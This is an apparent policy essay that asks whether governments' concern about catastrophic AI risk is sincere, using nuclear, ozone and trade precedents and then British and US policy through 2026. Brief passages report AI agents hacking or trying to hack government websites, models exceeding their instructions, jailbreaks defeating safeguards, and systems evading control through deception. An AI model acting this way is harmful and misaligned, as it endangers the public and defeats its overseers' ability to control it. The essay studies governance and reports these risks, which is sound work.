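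Some of this was visible at the time. In July 1946 the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, told Truman how American actions must look from abroad (*Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, 1946). He wrote that with $13 billion going to the armed forces, new tests at Bikini atoll and more bombs in production, the country seemed to be "only paying lip service to peace". Wallace had applied the cost test and judged the administration's priorities fairly, but a frightened government that expected an arms race would also have kept building bombs.

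Outsiders could also compare Baruch's plan with the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which was already public. Baruch had added the ban on vetoes and replaced international ownership of mines with a vaguer "dominion" over raw materials. A 1972 congressional study, available on GovInfo, shows that mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, so the change looks like a government sparing its own firms. But Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the team, had also advised that nobody could manage all the world's uranium sources, and prospectors later found uranium where experts in 1946 had not expected it.

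The persistence test is misleading here. By 1947 Oppenheimer himself wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks because he had decided that the Soviet Union could not be trusted, though he still feared an arms race. A government that drops a safety policy may likewise have stopped trusting its partners while still believing in the danger.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community only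 reduced their use and capped the industry's production capacity.

When negotiations on a treaty began in the 1980s, each side wanted the world to adopt what it had already done. Washington and its allies proposed a ban on sprays, while the Community proposed a cap on capacity, which would have let its producers expand output because they had partly idle plants. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, acknowledged in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that each proposal required little of its sponsors and a good deal of the other side.

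In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1986 an American industry group, followed by DuPont, accepted the need for international limits on CFCs. DuPont added that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Within two months the American government proposed a freeze, followed by phased cuts of up to 95 percent. Benedick recalls that some Europeans suspected a commercial plot. Critics in Britain and France, which had large CFC producers of their own, thought that DuPont had a secret lead in substitutes and that Washington was using the ozone issue to help the company.

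Scholars still disagree about DuPont's motives. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company came to see regulation as a commercial opportunity, since CFCs earned thin profits and new chemicals could earn more. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubts that any breakthrough in substitutes explains the change. DuPont had scaled back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. The company also had a simpler reason to want a treaty. An environmental group had sued to force the American government to regulate CFCs, and a treaty would at least limit DuPont's foreign competitors as well.

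DuPont's later behaviour does not suggest that it was impatient to profit from CFC substitutes. In early March 1988, six months after countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in emissions. On 15 March a large scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The new evidence is the most natural explanation for such a sudden change, although the company's preparations for a market in substitutes made the change much cheaper.

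The government's motives are easier to judge, because it had acted before there was much to gain. It banned CFC sprays against the industry's opposition, eight years before DuPont changed its mind. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the controls to the United States at $21 billion. It valued the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined the treaty. On these figures, the controls were worthwhile even without the strategic gain of selling substitutes abroad.

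Not all officials accepted this reasoning. In 1987 the press reported that the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, but President Reagan approved a strong negotiating position. That September, countries signed a protocol that required them to cut CFCs by half by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States dropped its objections to a fund to help poorer countries comply.

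Commercial gain therefore seems to have made the treaty easier to reach without making American support for it less sincere. If substitutes had been impossible, the American government would probably still have wanted limits on CFCs, but it would have faced more resistance at home and might have settled for weaker ones. The Europeans were suspicious mainly because DuPont's announcement and the American proposal came in the same autumn. Both also followed the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, so until DuPont changed its position again in 1988, nobody could tell from the timing whether the motive was commercial or environmental.

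### Australia's salmon ban

In 1975 Australia banned imports of salmon that had not been heat-treated, to keep foreign diseases out of its fish stocks. Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) twenty years later. Tasmania's salmon farms, which benefited from the ban, started only in the 1980s. Australia could not have introduced the ban to protect them, but might have kept it for that reason.

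The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant diseases lets each country decide how much risk to accept. In its 1998 ruling in *Australia – Salmon*, the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that a country may even aim for zero risk. But the agreement also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable differences in protection between comparable situations if these result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The judges could therefore ask whether Australia behaved the same way when a similar danger came from another product, without having to decide whether its officials were really afraid of fish diseases.

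Australia admitted whole frozen herring for use as bait, as well as live ornamental fish, though both could carry some of the same diseases as salmon. Anglers put bait straight into the water, whereas most imported salmon would have gone to a kitchen. The panel that first heard the case found that these imports were at least as risky as salmon.

The panel identified three "warning signals" of a disguised restriction:

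- the differences in protection were arbitrary or unjustifiable;
- they were substantial, since Australia banned one product and tolerated the others;
- Australia had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment.

A proper assessment had to evaluate how likely each disease was to enter and spread, and how far different precautions would reduce that likelihood. Australia's December 1996 report mostly established that disease was possible.

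Two further facts counted against Australia. Its 1995 draft report had recommended admitting ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions, but the final version recommended keeping the ban without adequately explaining the change. The panel suspected pressure from the domestic salmon industry. Australia also had no comparably strict controls on moving salmon within the country, even though some diseases were present in only some areas.

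The Appellate Body agreed that these signals together showed a disguised restriction, though none was conclusive alone. It rejected another factor on the panel's list, the discrimination between salmon and other fish, because this repeated the first warning signal.

Unequal protection against similar risks is not always a sign of protectionism. Nine months earlier, in a dispute over European beef, the Appellate Body had found that the European Community could not justify banning certain growth hormones in cattle while allowing other growth-promoting drugs in pigs. But it declined to infer a disguised restriction on trade, partly because the documents behind the ban showed deep and widespread anxiety about hormones in Europe. In both disputes, the judges worked from public records and did not need private evidence of what ministers intended.

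Australia's response shows that a government can pass an equal-treatment test by becoming stricter with everyone, whatever its original motive. In 1999 it admitted some salmon under strict conditions and tightened its rules on bait and ornamental fish. A new panel faulted some of the salmon conditions but no longer upheld the complaint about unequal protection.

### Applying this to AI

Three kinds of evidence from these disputes are now available for AI policy. One is the text of a proposed agreement, which shows which country has to disclose information or stop work first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. This argument is more useful for predicting how rivals will react than for judging what the proposer believes.

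Whether a government treats similar models equally is more informative. If it restricts a foreign model as dangerous, outsiders can check how it treats a domestic model with similar abilities, or its own armed forces' use of the same model. They can also compare successive drafts of AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act, and check whether officials gave a safety reason for each change. The history of Baruch's clause on mines suggests looking for technical reasons for a change as well as for lobbying.

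Private records take much longer to become public. The State Department published the notes of Baruch's August 1946 meeting in 1972, and the cables between Molotov and Stalin became available online only in 2020. If papers on AI decisions made in 2023 emerge as quickly as the American ones did, historians will be able to read them in 2049. Leaks and court cases may produce some sooner.

AI also differs from all three cases in ways that make motives harder to infer. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. They add that nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI development, and they see no obvious point at which more AI would stop adding strategic advantage. A country with a secure nuclear deterrent gains little from extra warheads, but one that accepts limits on AI might be giving up much more.

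The most serious difficulty is that researchers do not agree on the underlying science of AI risk. In 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Ozone science was not fully settled in 1987, because the flights that tied the Antarctic losses to chlorine were still under way when negotiations ended, but governments shared a tested theory of how chlorine destroys ozone and could measure the ozone itself. Fish pathologists could tell the WTO panel which diseases herring and salmon had in common. Researchers have no comparable way to rank the chance that an AI system will escape human control against the chance that it will help someone make a pathogen. A government accused of treating similar AI risks differently can reply that they are not similar, and outsiders will often be unable to prove it wrong.

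## Britain: the Bletchley summit and what followed

British ministers began talking about the risk of human extinction from AI in the spring of 2023, before most other governments did, and leaders from both main parties have since had to decide how to respond. No British-owned company builds frontier models, so ministers have had few domestic developers to protect but also little power over the technology they were warning about.

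### The turn of 2023

In the white paper of 29 March 2023, ministers proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles, such as fairness and accountability, in their own fields, with no new AI law or regulator. They mentioned existential risk only in passing, as something unlikely that officials should monitor. Two weeks earlier, they had promised about £900 million in the Budget for a supercomputer and other computing for AI research.

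On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce was supposed to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and help spread safe, reliable AI through the economy. A month later Sunak discussed existential threats with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the Financial Times against a race to "God-like AI", turned it into a group that researched the dangers of frontier models.

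Ministers therefore created Britain's first AI safety budget by redirecting an industrial one. This cost the Treasury nothing extra, but it meant giving up some of the capabilities ministers had first announced the money for.

On 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society, Sunak said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people need not lose sleep over this yet. Officials concluded in a paper on future risks, published around the same time, that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems. Sunak also announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, arguing that companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own systems.

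The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because developers failed to control them. The declaration does not mention extinction. It contains no binding obligations, so governments could sign it whether or not they were concerned about the risks.

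On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed that public bodies should help test new models before and after release. China did not join this agreement, which was not legally binding. Governments also backed a scientific report on AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### The case for strategy

Sunak announced a strategic aim himself. He told London Tech Week, an industry event, on 12 June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". At the time, his government had no plans for its own AI safety law.

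Britain had good reasons to want the role. It had left the EU, which was then finishing its AI Act, and its market was too small to make foreign developers follow British rules. DeepMind, the one leading laboratory based in London, had belonged to Google since 2014. A country in this position can hardly impose a standard, but it can help write one by getting involved early, which the firms that Büthe and Mattli surveyed rated as the main reason for success. Testing was one way to get involved, and it needed only a few dozen good researchers to develop methods that much larger countries might borrow.

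British politicians have since discussed the commercial benefits more openly. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs wrote that Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. They expected this to bring economic growth and "maximise influence over future AI development". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the same committee in July 2026 that Britain should fully develop its own products in a few areas, including chip design, life sciences, and trust and safety (transcript in Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). These statements show that Britain would profit if other countries took up strict testing, but they are poor evidence of what Sunak wanted three years earlier.

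Sunak also had domestic reasons to hold a summit. His party was far behind Labour in the polls, and he had to call an election within just over a year. The summit let him host foreign leaders and finish with a public conversation with Elon Musk.

More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, also signed an open letter objecting to the guest list. They said the summit favoured a few large companies and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. A House of Lords committee shared some of these concerns. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), it urged ministers to guard against regulatory capture and called for better governance and transparency in both the technology department and the new institute.

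Sunak's government also passed no AI law. In his October speech, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. That is a reasonable argument about a technology that changes every few months, but a government that wanted to host the world's safety debate without frightening investors would have made the same argument.

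### The reply

But Britain also put money and staff into AI safety. Sunak said its £100 million was more than any other country was spending. The taskforce recruited researchers from universities and leading laboratories, and its advisers included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The mix of advisers suggests officials had both loss of control and national security in mind.

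Inviting China also drew objections from Sunak's fellow Conservatives, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, who asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. If he had only wanted Western countries to adopt British tests, it would have been easier to leave China out. But China's attendance also made the summit more important, which brought its host more prestige. The invitation is therefore weak evidence that the government's concern was sincere.

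The institute's publications are better evidence, because they address the risks ministers had described. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed models. Several showed expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and several solved simple hacking exercises but struggled with university-level ones. Two completed short tasks as agents, taking a series of actions on their own, but failed at longer ones. Basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests, got past the safeguards of all five. Late that year the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on named Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. Testing whether models can act alone makes sense for officials worried about loss of control, and would do little to help British exporters.

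Some domestic critics thought the government was too worried about extinction. The Lords committee that warned of regulatory capture also dismissed "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" as exaggerated. It feared that these concerns would make Britain miss an "AI goldrush", according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. If talk of extinction had plainly served British industry, a committee keen on growth would have had less reason to complain.

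The promise of access proved less reliable. Shortly before the 2024 election, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access. So ministers knew within months of Bletchley that the voluntary system had sometimes failed. A government that considered such tests essential would at least have prepared a law to require them.

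### Labour's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim but did not include a bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

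Growth then became the government's priority. On 13 January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030 and special zones for data centres. Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative, wrote the plan. Later that month Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the plan would "accelerate growth and improve living standards", building on steps to ensure safety and public trust. He enclosed the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley.

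On 11 February Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, which about sixty countries had endorsed. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. By this account, Britain refused because the declaration was too weak. Critics suspected that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wanted to avoid a quarrel with President Trump. An unnamed Labour MP told the BBC that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States, and that American companies might stop working with the institute if Britain seemed too restrictive.

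Both explanations may be partly true. The text concentrated on inclusive and sustainable AI and contained little about the dangers the institute was studying. But signing it would not have stopped Britain from testing models or passing a stricter law, so its weakness alone was a poor reason to refuse. The MP's remark is anonymous and so only weak evidence, but it points to a conflict that shaped later decisions: the institute needed the goodwill of the companies it was testing.

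Three days after the Paris refusal, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement had "unleash growth" in its title and included a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Some researchers saw the new name as a concession to Washington, where "safety" had become an unpopular word. The name reflected the political audience more than the research, since bias had never been central to the institute's published tests and it continued to study loss of control.

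The government repeatedly delayed the bill. In February 2025 the press reported that ministers had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. In June 2026 a peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety", and attributed this to fear of impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

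### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and frontier AI soon took up more of his time than he had expected. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Around the same time, reports emerged that AI agents from American laboratories had hacked or tried to hack government websites in several countries. Narayan, who now had a seat in the Cabinet, responded at Labour's annual conference that countries had to build up their defences and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

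Narayan also said that he was much more focused on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that go beyond their instructions. He thought that turning these into an existential question required "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic. A minister trying to gain influence by frightening other countries with extinction would hardly have said this, which suggests that his concern about catastrophe was real and that he gave extinction much less weight. In the same interview he said that Britain wanted to be one of the "fundamental drivers" of the principles that might come out of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, so he evidently wanted to shape the rules as well as being concerned about catastrophe.

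But Narayan did not want a frontier AI law. He told a conference audience that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers replies that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but nothing forbids the training itself. Copyright law also does not stop a developer in California.

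Britain's weak position became obvious that same month, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation that the two are "American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. For several weeks, Britain's main safety policy depended on a decision by another government. Washington reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute resumed its work with models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

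On 12 October Narayan announced a package of defensive measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the main ones: using frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, preparing to contain AI agents that go wrong, and changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister justified the package by saying that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own models.

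A week later the government tabled an amendment to that bill. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as a broad power to inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise them if they refuse. A developer could fall under it if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it more mildly, as a way to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details left to later regulations and consultation with industry. Even on the milder reading, this was the first time since Bletchley that ministers had asked Parliament for compulsory powers aimed at risks from frontier AI. They did so in a bill about essential services, and the powers would depend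 on the later regulations.

The warnings grew stronger in November. On the 29th, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. It stressed its uncertainty, but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would work for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read part of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He also told them that AI appeared to have assisted a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced services offline.

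Burnham responded mainly through diplomacy. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" at the 2027 G20 summit, under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their work. The institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries. The plan is close to what Sunak wanted in 2023, but is tied to a more specific danger. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that the timetable will hold, given how much changed in Burnham's first four months.

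Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, then ruled out a British AI law. He told the BBC in early December that such a law was "not something any one country could pass", because it might cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

Reynolds has a point. The leading developers are abroad, so a British law would do little to stop a dangerous model from being built, and it might leave British hospitals and banks with older defences. But his fear may be exaggerated. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. If the difference between Britain and the EU is a guide, a law like the EU's would bring more delays but not a general cut-off, although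 companies could more easily do without the British market because it is smaller.

A law also doesn't have to cover everything. The Commons committee lists ten gaps in British rules, including no statutory right to test models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a model's deployment. Britain could make incident reporting mandatory for companies without waiting for the G20.

### Money, staff and powers

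Official figures allow a rough comparison between what Britain has spent on testing AI and what it has spent on building it.

| Year | Testing and safety | Computing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce | About £900 million for a supercomputer and AI research computing |
| 2024 | The institute keeps an annual budget | Labour shelves £1.3 billion of Conservative computing plans |
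| 2025 | About £66 million a year for the institute | About £1 billion to expand public AI computing by 2030, and up to £750 million for a revived supercomputer in Edinburgh |
| 2026 | £500 million more, shared with cyber defence | More than £28 billion of mostly private investment in AI growth zones |

At £66 million a year, the institute would receive £330 million over five years, less than a fifth of the public money promised for computing in 2025. In 2023, the ratio of institute funding to computing funding was one to nine. The comparison is imperfect because some of the computing serves other sciences and some is used by the institute's own researchers. Labour kept the institute in 2024 while shelving much larger computing projects, which suggests that ministers did not regard safety testing as optional.

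The institute will get only part of the £500 million announced in 2026, because the money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It comes on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Narayan told MPs in July that the growth zones had received almost no public finance. The state has helped them mainly by speeding up planning and permits, and critics say that American companies there also get cheap electricity. Public spending therefore understates how much Britain has done to promote AI. In the same session Narayan said that he had negotiated for 100,000 advanced AI chips, which he called the largest deployment in Europe.

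The institute's technical staff grew from a little over 30 in the spring of 2024 to more than 100 by October 2026. That month, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the institute to Britain's factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four people for thousands of mills. Parliament had created the inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The AI institute has the opposite problem, with many more experts than the first inspectorate but no law to enforce. Its founding document in 2023 stated that it was not a regulator, and the Commons committee found in November 2026 that it still was not one. It cannot demand a model, make a company disclose an incident or delay a release.

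Britain does best on the persistence test, because the institute has kept growing through a change of party, a new prime minister and American hostility to the word "safety". It also does fairly well on fit, since the institute studies the dangers that ministers describe, though much of the new money and legislation is for defence against ordinary cyberattacks. It does less well on the cost test, because testing is cheap and may earn Britain influence and exports, and ministers have backed away whenever safety threatened investment or access to American models. The own-firms test is not very informative because Britain has no leading developer of its own, although ministers have not imposed binding rules on Google DeepMind in London either. Little can be concluded from the timing, as the warnings of 2026 followed new evidence of danger but also came just before Britain's G20 presidency. On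 the private record, the best document so far is the institute's letter to Burnham, but he asked the institute to publish it within a day, so it isn't evidence of what officials say in private. British governments have most likely been sincerely worried about catastrophe since 2023, and have also seen an opportunity in it. There is much less evidence that they fear extinction enough to give up anything they badly want.

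## The United States under Biden: safety rules and chip export controls

Most of the companies whose models Britain wanted to test were American, and so were the designers of the chips they used. President Joe Biden's administration could therefore order the leading developers to report on their models and cut off a rival's supply of computing power, neither of which Britain could do. It did both and justified both on national security grounds, so it is hard to tell how much either policy was motivated by fear of AI itself.

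### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects from workers' rights to visas, and its main safety rule was a reporting requirement.

Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the Commerce Department chose a better definition, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone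 with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report it too. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the 10²⁶ threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

The order defined dual-use models by the serious risks they could pose. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. The provisions on evading control and self-copying would do nothing for American exports, and they make little sense unless somebody in the administration took loss of control seriously.

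But the duty was light, because the reporting rule required companies to share the results of any tests they ran, not to run them. Companies did not need a licence to train a model or permission to release one, and officials gained no power to stop them.

Part of the explanation is legal. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents collect information from industry about what the country can produce for its defence. The act was a much better basis for collecting information than for licensing software. Relying on it also meant that officials had to describe AI safety as a matter of national defence, whatever worried them most, so the order's security language is weak evidence of their motives.

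### The institute and Harris's speech

On 1 November the Department of Commerce (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the government's standards agency. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and give researchers places to run the tests. Like its British counterpart, it could not compel companies to cooperate. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these agreements were not legally binding.

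The institute had very little money. NIST could give it up to $10 million from a research budget that Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million (Szakal (2024), *NIST Budget Update*). Britain had given its taskforce more than ten times as much. NIST's director told Congress that the agency had to freeze hiring that year (Taylor (2024), *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). In its next budget request, the administration asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, including the institute, but Biden left office before Congress had passed a budget for that year. The CHIPS Act of 2022, by comparison, provided $52 billion for making semiconductors and for related research. Chip factories cost far more than tests, and Congress made some of these choices, but an administration that saw AI as an urgent threat to humanity could have found more than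 $10 million.

On the day of the Commerce announcement, Vice President Kamala Harris said at the American embassy in London that AI could enable cyberattacks on a new scale and biological weapons that endangered millions of lives (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She said people called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. Her examples were of catastrophic misuse, and she did not mention losing control of AI.

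She then broadened the term "existential" to include harms to individuals. If a faulty algorithm removes a pensioner from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said the definition of AI safety had to cover the full range of these harms.

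This made "existential" almost useless as a guide to what the government feared. But the speech continued the administration's earlier work, such as its 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt with discrimination and privacy. Harris's argument that the definition of existential risk was too narrow, made in her most prominent speech on AI, also fits badly with the Tsinghua scholar's view that Washington promotes that definition because it favours American companies.

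Some supporters of American standards thought she had still conceded too much. Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, wanted Washington to persuade other countries to accept the standards it was developing with industry. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, Castro complained that the United States had "the most to lose" from endorsing concerns about existential risk, because few other signatories had frontier companies to regulate. If officials had raised the alarm to spread American standards, at least one advocate of spreading them thought this was a mistake.

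### A busy week

Biden signed his order on a Monday. That Wednesday, the day the summit began, Harris spoke and the Commerce Department announced its institute. The timing was deliberate. On 26 October, the day Sunak announced Britain's institute, Harris's press secretary said that her trip would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI (Allen (2023), in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*). The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) likewise presented the week's measures as demonstrating American leadership. Jersey Evening Post's *Vice President Harris sets out measures to limit risk* (2023) noted the contrast with Sunak's ambitions at the time, reporting that Harris would stress continued American leadership.

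The Bletchley summit explains the timing of Biden's executive order better than its contents. The White House had said it was preparing an order in July, when it announced voluntary safety commitments by leading companies, and the final text fills 36 pages of small print. The US AI Safety Institute looks more hurried. The Commerce Department announced it six days after Sunak announced Britain's, and months before Congress settled its funding. Washington would probably have regulated frontier models without the summit, but it might not have set up an institute that week or given it almost the same name as Britain's.

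Officials were open about wanting to lead on standards. The order's section "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad" gave the Commerce Secretary 270 days to write a plan for promoting AI standards, and directed the Secretary of State to encourage allies to support commitments like those of the American companies. Harris hoped that American policies would "serve as a model for global policy". In October 2024, Biden's national security adviser said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the United States could not lead the world if people did not trust its systems, and that earning this trust meant developing standards for evaluating AI.

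Sullivan saw safety as both good in itself and useful to American leadership. That is weak evidence of bad faith, but the benefit to leadership offsets part of the institute's burden on the United States, which was already small.

### Three rounds of chip controls

The policy of denying China advanced chips began before 2023. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (September 2022), Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The United States had already used export controls against Russia, and he called them a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

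Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the first round of chip export controls. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) said China could use the chips to build better weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. A second round followed on 17 October 2023, thirteen days before Biden's AI order. In the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications". The third round, the AI Diffusion Rule, came out a week before Biden left office.

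| Date | What the rules restricted | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment for China, and American help for its most advanced chip factories | Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance |
| October 2023 | More types of chip, and sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Chinese military modernisation, including uses of AI |
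| January 2025 | Large chip orders from most of the world, and the weights of the most advanced closed models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, surveillance and American leadership |

The second round of controls largely closed a loophole in the first. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had stayed within the first limits by making versions for China with slower connections between chips. The bureau therefore stopped using connection speed as a criterion and added a limit on performance density.

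The Diffusion Rule was far more ambitious. It sorted countries into tiers, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Eighteen allies could buy unlimited chips. Most other countries could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips, not counting small orders and sales to approved data-centre companies. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying advanced chips. Trusted companies from close allies could build data centres around the world but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one country outside the allied group. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States.

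The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

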